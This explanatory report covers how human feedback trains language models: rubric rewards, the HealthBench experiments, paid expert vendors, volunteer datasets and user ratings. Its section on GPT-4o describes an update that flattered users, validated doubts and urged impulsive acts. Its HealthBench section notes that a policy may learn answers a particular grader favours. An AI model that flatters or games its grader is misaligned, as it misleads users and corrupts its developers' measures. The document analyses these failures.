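Here k is the number of criteria and w is the weight of each one. The grader sets c to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a long rubric doesn't produce bigger rewards than a short one. A verifiable reward is the simplest case, with a single criterion such as "the final answer is 42".

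One of the study's rubrics covers a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls had a weight of 0.9, and an answer earned those points by avoiding the mistake described.

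Suppose answer A does the calculation correctly and recommends giving all 780 units at once. Answer B recommends 150 units and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
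| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that the base deficit means severe acidosis | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't give the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **5.3 in total** | **2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45** | **2.9 / 5.3 = 0.55** |

The grader scored 16 answers to each prompt in this way during training. Answer B correctly scores higher, but answer A gets 0.45 despite recommending about five times the safe dose, and one more "important" criterion about the arithmetic would have put it ahead. In a weighted sum, several small strengths can outweigh a dangerous mistake unless the expert foresees the mistake and gives it enough weight.

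Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of the AI company Cohere, raised a broader objection. She told The Verge that reinforcement learning needs a single reward and isn't very good at finding solutions when several conflicting values have to coexist. A rubric makes the conflict visible, but the people who write it still have to resolve it in advance by choosing the weights.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without fixed weights. The grader saw the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, though it's harder to see where a score came from. A third version applied the same generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", to every prompt. It did worse because the criteria missed what each question required.

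Rubrics can also help where automatic checks exist. A check on the final answer to a maths problem accepts a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes work that uses rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning steps. It also describes work in which combining verifiable rewards with rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

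### HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to evaluate models. It has 5,000 conversations about health, for which clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. In an example that The Verge describes, someone asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and an answer can earn points for 19 things, including advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. A language model applies the criteria, so developers can test each new model without asking clinicians to grade its answers.

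Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to test whether training on rubrics improves a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts from existing collections. They had too few rubrics by human experts, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write them, guided by a reference answer to each question. The comparison model trained on the same prompts, but its grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to this baseline. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

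The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is in one way more convincing than the 31% gain on HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini graded answers both during training and in the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the 31% may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has known correct answers, so persuasive wording can't raise a policy's score.

A second experiment compared rubrics written by human experts with rubrics written by models. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

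| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's rating, no guidance | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did no better than the ones a model wrote from a reference answer. The 1.1-point difference is too small to mean much, since a very similar set-up scored 37.2% elsewhere in the same study. The weakest rubric method beat rating with a reference answer by only 0.3 points in the table, although Gunjal and colleagues conclude that it was significantly better. The clearest result is that the grader needs some guidance specific to the question, from a reference answer, a rubric or both.

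The experts' importance labels didn't seem to matter much. A model trained without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with them. Cutting the rubrics down to the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so including the minor criteria helped more than labeling their importance.

These results raise doubts about paying a doctor for ten hours to write a rubric when the doctor could write a good answer and let a model write the rubric from it. However, the model being trained was small and learned from much stronger models. GPT-4o may well be able to specify what a good answer from a 7-billion-parameter model should contain. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to write their rubrics, and they buy rubrics specifically for tasks on which their own models fail. Gunjal and colleagues also suspect that models are bad at writing pitfalls, because that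 requires anticipating the mistakes that people in the field would worry about.

The researchers also checked whether rubrics bring a model's judgements closer to those of medical professionals. They took answers that practitioners had approved for about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, wrote a worse version of each, and asked models of various sizes to score both. Every model picked the approved answer more often when it had the rubric, and the smallest improved most. But spotting a deliberately worsened answer is easier than resolving most real disagreements between doctors. The study also doesn't measure how often two physicians would write the same criteria or agree on whether an answer meets them. If they often differ, a policy trained on one physician's rubrics learns that physician's priorities as well as medical knowledge.

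### The market for experts in late 2026

The vendor most closely associated with expert work is Mercor, which three 19-year-olds started in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. According to The Verge, Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. When the engineers complained about missing pay, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to sell directly to AI developers instead of going through Scale AI.

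In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. He said its network included more than five million experts. Far fewer work at any one time; The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports 30,000 contractors in August, who together earned more than $4 million a day. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* put the daily total at over $1.5 million in November 2025.

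| Vendor | Experts | Revenue | Examples of hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Over 5 million in its network, about 30,000 active | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $16 to over $100 |
| Surge AI | Advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey partners | Reportedly over $1 billion in 2024 | About $30 |
| Scale AI | Over 700,000 graduates | Reportedly $870 million in 2024, with $2 billion expected for 2025 | About $35 |

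Mercor's revenue figure comes from a financial document that The Information obtained and the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). About two-thirds of the revenue goes to contractors. Nobody has good statistics on the whole market, but investors and insiders told The Verge that developers were spending over $10 billion on data in 2025, most of it from about five companies.

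Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, describes offers of $100 an hour or more, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 or more. Typical earnings look lower. Dividing $4 million a day among 30,000 people gives each about $133, or 80 minutes' pay at $100 an hour, so most contractors must either work short days or earn well below those rates. Nieman Lab spoke to a journalist who made about $35 an hour on Scale AI's Outlier platform, not much more than some general raters earn.

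Demand is strongest for work that is valuable and reasonably easy to check. Vendors told The Verge that software engineering was the largest field, followed by finance and consulting. Law was also popular, but lawyers' work had proved harder to verify. The Verge also found job listings for chefs, police sergeants and experts in early-teen humour.

The vendors depend on very few customers. Mercor got about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Zhidongxi reports that Meta, a Mercor customer, paused its work with the company after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive in June 2025, rival developers quickly took their business elsewhere because they no longer saw Scale AI as neutral. Some later returned.

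Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to attract more clients there, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs already spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. The founders of Scale AI and another competitor, Micro1, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Foody denies that Mercor helps anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, Kulikova reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

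### Why projects stop without notice

Two days after Katya joined her first Mercor project, the company paused it, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone it was over. She had been counting on the money for an apartment deposit. Dzieza heard similar stories across the industry. On Surge AI's platform, workers may log in to find no tasks and no explanation.

The way developers buy data explains much of this. Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor for data from chemists. The chemists work until there's enough for a batch, then wait while the developer trains on it and looks at the results. The developer may then want more of the same, only organic chemistry, or nothing. If the next batch needs harder tasks, the vendor's price estimate is wrong, and it may cut pay or tell people to work faster. Vendors often get little warning themselves. Since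 the experts are independent contractors, it costs a vendor almost nothing to keep too many of them waiting.

Pay can also fall while the work stays the same. Mercor had about 5,000 people labelling Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In November 2025 it ended the project, removed them from its chat system and invited them to a new project at $16 an hour, which turned out to be the same job. Wilkins, in *Short Changed*, also reports that Mercor ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at lower rates. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. In the six months to March 2026, workers filed three class actions against the company, arguing that it controls them so closely that they are really employees.

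Experts under time pressure also turn to chatbots, as some general raters do. One retail specialist wrote questions about inventory dashboards that were meant to stump a model. After her target time per task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she switched off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to make her request harder for a model to answer. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-generated. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for similar shortcuts.

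### Does human data cost more than compute?

High prices for expert work have led to the claim that AI developers now spend more on people than on chips. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for leading models. They compared the total revenue of major vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total cost of the final training runs of models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

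But before a model's final training run, developers spend heavily on experiments, generating synthetic data and training models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%, over slightly later periods. These are rough estimates for three companies, but all are far below half.

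Vendors' revenue also includes data for the experiments and the unreleased models, so it makes more sense to compare it with all of this compute. Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 would stay at or above 1 only if final runs made up at least about a third of the total. At OpenAI's share, data would cost about 0.3 times as much as compute, and at MiniMax's share, about 0.7 times. Scale AI and Surge AI together took in roughly $2 billion from many customers in 2024, about 40% of what OpenAI alone spent on R&D compute.

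Vendor revenue also includes work unrelated to the models on Zhu and Kang's list. Scale AI has labelled images for self-driving cars and sells software and services to governments. Google has also been a Scale AI customer, but the list contains no Google model. Vendor revenue leaves out the experts that developers hire directly, which lowers the estimate of data costs. Zhu and Kang also found that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the increase in data costs to Mercor, which had barely started in 2023, and don't expect such growth to continue.

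Zhu and Kang's claim is more plausible for a single round of fine-tuning. They cite MiniMax-M1, a model trained with about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 samples. They assume that human labelling would have cost $100 per sample, or $14 million in total, which is 28 times the cost of the compute. Their smaller example is SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. They estimate its 600 annotations at about $60,000, compared with $360 for compute.

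The size of the MiniMax estimate depends mostly on the assumed price of $100 per sample. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still have cost more than the compute for that run at any average price above $3.57 per sample. But they don't show that people labelled the samples, and they acknowledge that the data could have come from another model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's finding that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. This doesn't establish where M1's samples came from, but it casts doubt on pricing all of them as human work. Even the full $14 million would be only a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025.

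For a rubric written by a professional, $100 is probably too low a price, because it buys one hour of a well-paid expert and a difficult rubric can take ten. At $1,000 each, 140,000 rubrics would cost $140 million before the vendor's margin, almost exactly MiniMax's compute bill for the year. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, so a developer on that scale could order 100,000 such rubrics for $100 million and still spend more on compute.

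## Volunteers

A project that can't afford a data vendor can ask volunteers for feedback. Volunteers help because they want the project to succeed. Voters on Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, are also unpaid, but they mostly come to use the models.

OpenAssistant is the best-documented attempt to build a chat assistant with volunteers. It started in January 2023, about seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. The German non-profit LAION asked the public to help collect data for "the largest and most open alternative to ChatGPT". One of the founders, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher, announced the first dataset that April in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* (2023).

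### One small task at a time

Volunteers can leave whenever they like, so a project that asks each of them for a whole conversation will collect many unfinished ones. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) explains how OpenAssistant reduced this problem by splitting the work into single steps. The website gave a volunteer one task, such as writing an opening prompt, replying as the assistant, writing the user's next message, labelling someone else's message or ranking several replies. Others could still build on the work of a volunteer who did one task and never came back.

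The volunteers' messages formed conversation trees. Two volunteers might each reply to an opening prompt, a third might respond to one of those replies as the user, and so on. Any path from the opening prompt down the tree read as an ordinary conversation. The trees supplied example answers and comparisons, because volunteers also ranked replies to the same message.

Three volunteers reviewed each opening prompt, and the software dropped the tree if they judged the prompt spam or unsuitable. Otherwise it assigned writing, reviewing and ranking tasks until the tree reached its target size, nine messages when the paper appeared. A moderator could halt a tree at any point, and the software halted one when more than 25 people had declined to reply to the same message.

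Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. For every pair of replies, the method counts how many volunteers preferred each one. It then accepts these results from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. For example, if two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, all three put A and B above C, so the method accepts those results first. It then accepts A over B, by two votes to one, and the final order is A, B, C. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the method would discard the weakest of the three results.

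OpenAssistant gave its volunteers points for each task. Writing a reply as the assistant earned more than writing an opening prompt because it took more effort and often required research. Leaderboards showed the top scorers by day, week, month and overall. Points per task can reward rushing, just as pay per task does, so the site held back many of the points until other volunteers had judged the message. A reply gained points if they ranked it highly and lost points if they marked it as spam.

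Volunteers also did most of the moderation. The software removed messages that several people flagged as spam, and moderators reviewed those flagged for problems such as hate speech or personal information. There were far fewer moderators than users, so the moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the users with the most down-votes, reports and negative labels. The rules forbade pasting in text from ChatGPT. The team banned people who did so and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can't catch everything.

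### More prompts than anyone could answer

By the first release, more than 13,500 volunteers had completed over 625,000 tasks. The dataset contained 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages, about 8,600 of which came from AI models. But 78% of the conversation trees contained only an opening prompt. OpenAssistant's final dataset, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, shows what the project had collected seven months later.

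| Conversation trees | First release, April 2023 | Final release, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 10,968 | 13,854 |
| Waiting, with only an opening prompt | 52,159 | 44,550 |
| Growing, under review or stopped | 3,370 | 12,238 |
| **Total** | **66,497** | **70,642** |

Writing opening prompts was so popular that the project had to hold a lottery to choose which prompts would continue. Replying as the assistant took much longer, since a good reply could require looking things up. Many volunteers still said they enjoyed replying most because the topics were so varied, so the shortage of replies seems to have come more from the effort involved than from dislike of the task.

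Volunteers wrote far more opening prompts than they could turn into finished trees. A finished tree of nine messages required 36 tasks, not counting the ranking of replies: one opening prompt, eight further messages and three reviews of each message. Volunteers wrote about one opening prompt for every nine tasks they completed, rather than one for every 36. At 36 tasks per tree, all their work could have finished about 17,000 trees, so most of the 66,497 prompts could not have led to one. These figures are approximate because the settings changed during the project.

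The leftover prompts still had some value, because the reinforcement learning step of RLHF can use prompts without human answers. OpenAssistant published more than 64,000 opening prompts as a separate file. It couldn't get as much of the careful writing and checking that customers pay vendors for.

Volunteers' progress also slowed, from nearly 130 finished trees a day between mid-January and mid-April to only about 14 a day from then until early November.

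### Who turned up

The average volunteer completed about 46 tasks, but a few very active people contributed a large share of the data. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents these people's values and interests.

The team also surveyed contributors through the project's Discord chat server and received 270 responses. The median age was 26, and 89.1% of respondents identified as male. About 41% found the tasks repetitive and 21% didn't, but 62% found them enjoyable and more than 95% were glad they had contributed. The survey is weak evidence about why people left, because respondents were only about 2% of the volunteers and anyone who had grown bored and stopped checking Discord was unlikely to answer.

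Publicity strongly affected the mix of languages. In November, English and Spanish made up 69% of the messages in the finished trees. English was the language of the community that started the project, and Spanish was well represented because prominent people in Spanish-speaking machine learning had promoted the project. The finished trees contained 295 messages in Esperanto and 274 in Basque, but only 80 in Arabic and one in Bengali. The whole dataset had 14 messages in Hindi, none of them in a finished tree.

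### How the models fared

The OpenAssistant team fine-tuned several open models on the data. The table compares some of them with the version of ChatGPT available at the time. The first score is a chess-style rating based on language models' judgements of the answers. OpenAI Evals is a general set of tests, and HumanEval measures the share of programming problems for which the model writes working code.

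| Model and training | Rating by AI judges | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Falcon-40B, best-ranked OpenAssistant conversations only | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon-40B, OpenAssistant mixed with other datasets | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-30B, imitating OpenAssistant answers | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA-30B, after RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

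AI judges ranked one of the Falcon models above ChatGPT, but its code worked on only 9% of the programming problems, compared with 72% for ChatGPT. Users also told the team that OpenAssistant's models sounded less robotic than commercial ones. A plausible explanation is that the volunteers' conversations taught the models a good conversational style but couldn't supply skills the underlying models lacked.

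RLHF improved OpenAssistant's models less than it had improved InstructGPT. AI judges rated LLaMA higher after RLHF, but its OpenAI Evals score barely changed and its programming score fell. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because of who wrote the ranked answers. OpenAI's raters had ranked answers written by the model in training, while OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked answers written by other volunteers. OpenAssistant's reward model therefore learned from human-written answers but had to score machine-written ones. The team planned to collect rankings of its own models' answers, which would have required another large round of work from volunteers.

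Kilcher announced the end of Open Assistant in October 2023. Willison reports in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the team considered the project a success because others had used its dataset for training, but could no longer justify the overhead of running the infrastructure and moderation. JuliaBonita complained on GitHub, in *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, that the leaders had left supporters without clear news. Someone on the team's side replied that all the founders had other obligations and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to help manage the project.

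### Aya and under-served languages

Cohere For AI, the non-profit arm of Cohere, ran the Aya project for a year to collect data in languages that AI developers had neglected. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered on the project's website. They produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, 31 of which had very little existing data. Volunteers wrote most of the pairs from scratch, edited others and rated one another's work, so the dataset consists mainly of example answers rather than comparisons.

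Malagasy had the most entries, 14,597, while English made up only about 2% of the dataset. Paid raters can also work in many languages, as HelpSteer3 showed, but a company has little commercial reason to order thousands of examples in Malagasy. Volunteers had other reasons to write them. The Telugu team added every example it could find of Sathakam, a traditional form of poetry that chatbots barely understood. Some contributors wrote entries with their grandparents.

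*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) also reports these motives, drawing on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open model projects. An Aya organiser said that data can be easier to collect for neglected languages, because their speakers know what it's like to be left out and are eager to help. A developer of Thai models likewise said it was easy to find partners for building Thai datasets. Masakhane, a grassroots group for African languages, offers its contributors mentoring in programming and academic writing, and several have gone on to graduate study abroad.

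Some languages had few contributors despite the volunteers' enthusiasm. The median was 15 per language, and in 12 languages five or fewer people wrote everything. One person supplied all of the Zulu data, and another supplied all of the Sindhi. A model trained on this data learns one person's style and mistakes along with the language. But the alternative for Zulu or Sindhi may have been machine translation, which can miss the cultural context.

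Aya accepted anyone fluent in a language, whether or not they knew anything about AI, and some people misunderstood the task. One contributor submitted 3,684 entries in which the prompt was a piece of text with no instruction and the answer was its continuation. Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced a quality score based on other volunteers' ratings. They also encouraged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and the answers became much longer. Raters approved longer entries slightly more often, but Singh and colleagues caution that length doesn't necessarily mean quality.

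Aya's volunteers also wrote templates, which are reusable instructions that turn every item in an existing dataset into a prompt and an answer. For example, a template asking for a summary can turn thousands of news articles and their summaries into thousands of training examples. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a model for 101 languages whose training data included 18.9 million examples made from such templates, in 51 languages. Writing one good template adds far more data than spending the same time on a single answer, though the examples are less varied.

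### Training volunteers in person

The organisers of the French project PIAF put close supervision of volunteers ahead of the volume of data. Etalab, the French government's open data team, and the company reciTAL held weekly events where volunteers, at first mainly from the public sector, wrote questions about Wikipedia articles and marked the answers in the text. Staff guided the sessions and gave short talks on how AI works. *Project PIAF* (Keraron, Lancrenon and colleagues, 2020) explains that the organisers avoided Amazon Mechanical Turk because they wanted full control of the process and fair treatment for the participants.

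The first dataset contained 3,835 question-and-answer pairs from 285 volunteers, an average of about 13.5 each. Meanwhile, another team was building a larger French dataset, FQuAD, with only 18 annotators. Keraron and colleagues argue that having 285 contributors reduced the risk of a model learning the habits of a few writers.

Their results offer limited support for this. They started with a model trained on machine-translated questions and added either the PIAF pairs or a similar number of FQuAD pairs. On a test drawn from FQuAD, the model scored 79.5 with PIAF and 79.1 with FQuAD, a difference too small to settle the matter. Models did much worse on PIAF's questions than on FQuAD's, which the team took as a sign that PIAF's were harder. But flawed questions may explain some of the gap. When the team examined 191 pairs, about 10% were ambiguous or had an answer the team disagreed with,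 even though the volunteers had been trained.

### Work that volunteers can't easily take on

Volunteers are most useful when a task is short and requires knowledge they already have. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation that develops language models, received over 60,000 responses to surveys about toxic text. Judging whether a Polish sentence is offensive takes a native speaker a few seconds. But a small internal team did most of the model training because few people in Poland had the expertise. SpeakLeash had about 100 active members on Discord and over 3,500 passive ones.

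Linåker and colleagues found relatively little open collaboration during post-training, the stage at which developers use most human feedback. Competition made companies reluctant to share unfinished models, the methods required technical skill, and the work moved so quickly that outside contributions were hard to coordinate. This is a serious obstacle for RLHF, which depends on fresh comparisons. A volunteer who writes about a favourite subject may have no interest in comparing two answers about tax forms a few months later.

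Long expert tasks are also harder to staff with volunteers. A doctor might gladly review a few answers for a cause she believes in, but she is less likely to spend whole days writing rubrics without pay. Even Aya paid for some demanding work, hiring professional annotators to correct machine-translated test prompts in six languages, where one mistranslated word could make a question meaningless.

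Volunteers can also stop working because of events in their lives. Aya's volunteers were active on only five days on average. Its Burmese team began with 35 motivated people, who withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar, and the Armenian coordinator left because of a conflict in Armenia. The organisers tried to thank committed contributors with gifts, but shipping a T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294. A vendor might also lose workers in a war, but it could look for replacements and pay them to start quickly.

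### The case for and against volunteer data

The strongest argument for volunteer data is that anyone can use it. Data vendors often forbid their customers to publish what they buy, while OpenAssistant and Aya released their datasets under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Researchers can check the data for flaws and train on it without asking permission. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* shows that one of the company's training libraries can download OpenAssistant's April 2023 data automatically. Some volunteers may dislike that a rich company can benefit from their unpaid work, but OpenAssistant told them the dataset would be public.

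Published data also protects a project from a vendor's prices, waiting lists and changes of ownership. In early 2023, the main alternative for open projects was to train on text generated by commercial language models. Most openly available instruction datasets came from these models, and some had licences that prohibited commercial use.

The savings are harder to estimate because nobody recorded how long OpenAssistant's tasks took. If they averaged three minutes, 625,000 tasks would take 31,250 hours. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey of American data workers, that work would cost about $470,000 before a vendor's margin. This is a lot for a volunteer group but little for a leading developer, which helps explain why large companies mostly pay for feedback.

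Paying lets those companies order questions on a particular subject, specify who writes them and agree a delivery date. Volunteer projects have less control over what they receive and when. Aya's organisers hoped to cover 101 languages, but some received too few contributions to include, while Wolof, which wasn't on the original list, received enough to be added. OpenAssistant's new members arrived in waves as YouTube videos about the project appeared. The people who see such a video, have free time and want to help an AI project are also a narrow group, and an organiser can't correct that simply by asking for more volunteers.

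## Feedback from people using AI products

People using a chatbot can give feedback without meaning to help train it. Someone who asks it to fix a spreadsheet formula may press a thumbs-down button or complain that the new formula doesn't work either. Developers with popular products collect such signals constantly. The prompts come from real use, the answers come from the current model, and developers don't have to hire raters. But users have no instructions to follow, rarely explain themselves, and often can't tell whether an answer they like is correct.

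### The signals users leave

Some developers occasionally show users of their products two answers and ask which is better. The user's choice is a comparison, so the developer can train a reward model on it directly.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, usually without another to compare it with. The developer can train a model to predict how likely users are to press thumbs-up for a given prompt and answer, and use the prediction as a reward. The developer can also train the policy to imitate the answers users liked.

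Other signals are implicit, because the user is trying to get something done. If someone corrects a draft email inside the product, the corrected version can count as preferred over the original. But the user may only have added a colleague's name, which doesn't show whether the draft was good. Retries are also ambiguous. Someone who asks for a second answer to the same prompt may have disliked the first, or may want more ideas for a birthday present.

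Follow-up messages are more informative because they often explain what was wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations.

| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
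| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Messages with feedback were 21 times as common as praise, and they made up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn. In some of these messages, users were clarifying their own vague requests, so not all of them were complaints about the model.

Few people give explicit ratings. Even on Arena, where people come to compare chatbots, visitors cast only about one vote for every 8.5 conversations, according to its chief executive's totals in Angelopoulos, *$100M in eight months* (2026). Some of those conversations probably took place in modes that don't ask for a vote.

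The people who rate answers may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the others rate an answer. The developer gets nine thumbs up and ten thumbs down, so most ratings are negative even though 90% of users are satisfied. This bias partly cancels out when a company compares two versions of a model, as long as the same kinds of people rate both. It is a bigger problem in training, because the model learns to give answers that the users who leave ratings prefer.

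### GPT-4o learns to flatter

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI started releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

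OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

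For example, suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, but on the thumbs signal they score 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = **0.72** | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = **0.72** |

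Neither signal has changed, but with the higher weight, training reinforces the flattery.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the ratings. It called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. People seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users. That test had much the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on what users liked at the time. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user data. It later called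 this the wrong decision.

Paid raters can reward flattery too. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that agrees with the user to a correct one, and that reward models do the same. Users have an extra reason to prefer agreement, because the opinion or business plan being judged is their own.

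After the episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible, but long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. A user may press thumbs-up within seconds when a chatbot encourages them to quit their job, then regret the decision months later, and the developer may never find out. Counting how often people return isn't a safe substitute, because some may return out of emotional over-reliance, which OpenAI lists among the risks of sycophancy.

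### Training on ordinary conversations

Jin and colleagues tried to use what people write after a disappointing answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on WildChat users' messages in two ways.

The first method turns users' complaints into preference pairs. If a user replies "could you provide more details?", the model rewrites its earlier answer to include them. The researchers then train on the pair with direct preference optimization (DPO), using the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

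The second method covers requests that got no feedback. A language model summarises each user's past conversations as a profile, which might record that the user likes statistics and concrete evidence. The policy writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using the profile. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the training pair.

The researchers tested the results by having OpenAI's o3 model compare each system's answers with ChatGPT's original ones and judge which the user would prefer.

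| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the complaint | 46.3% |
| Reward model without user profiles | 47.9% |
| Reward model with user profiles | 51.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% |

Complaints helped, but most of the improvement didn't depend on them. Rewriting without seeing the complaint gained 13.8 points, and seeing it added another 5.7. In a small study with ten human judges, both new methods beat the untrained model in over 70% of comparisons.

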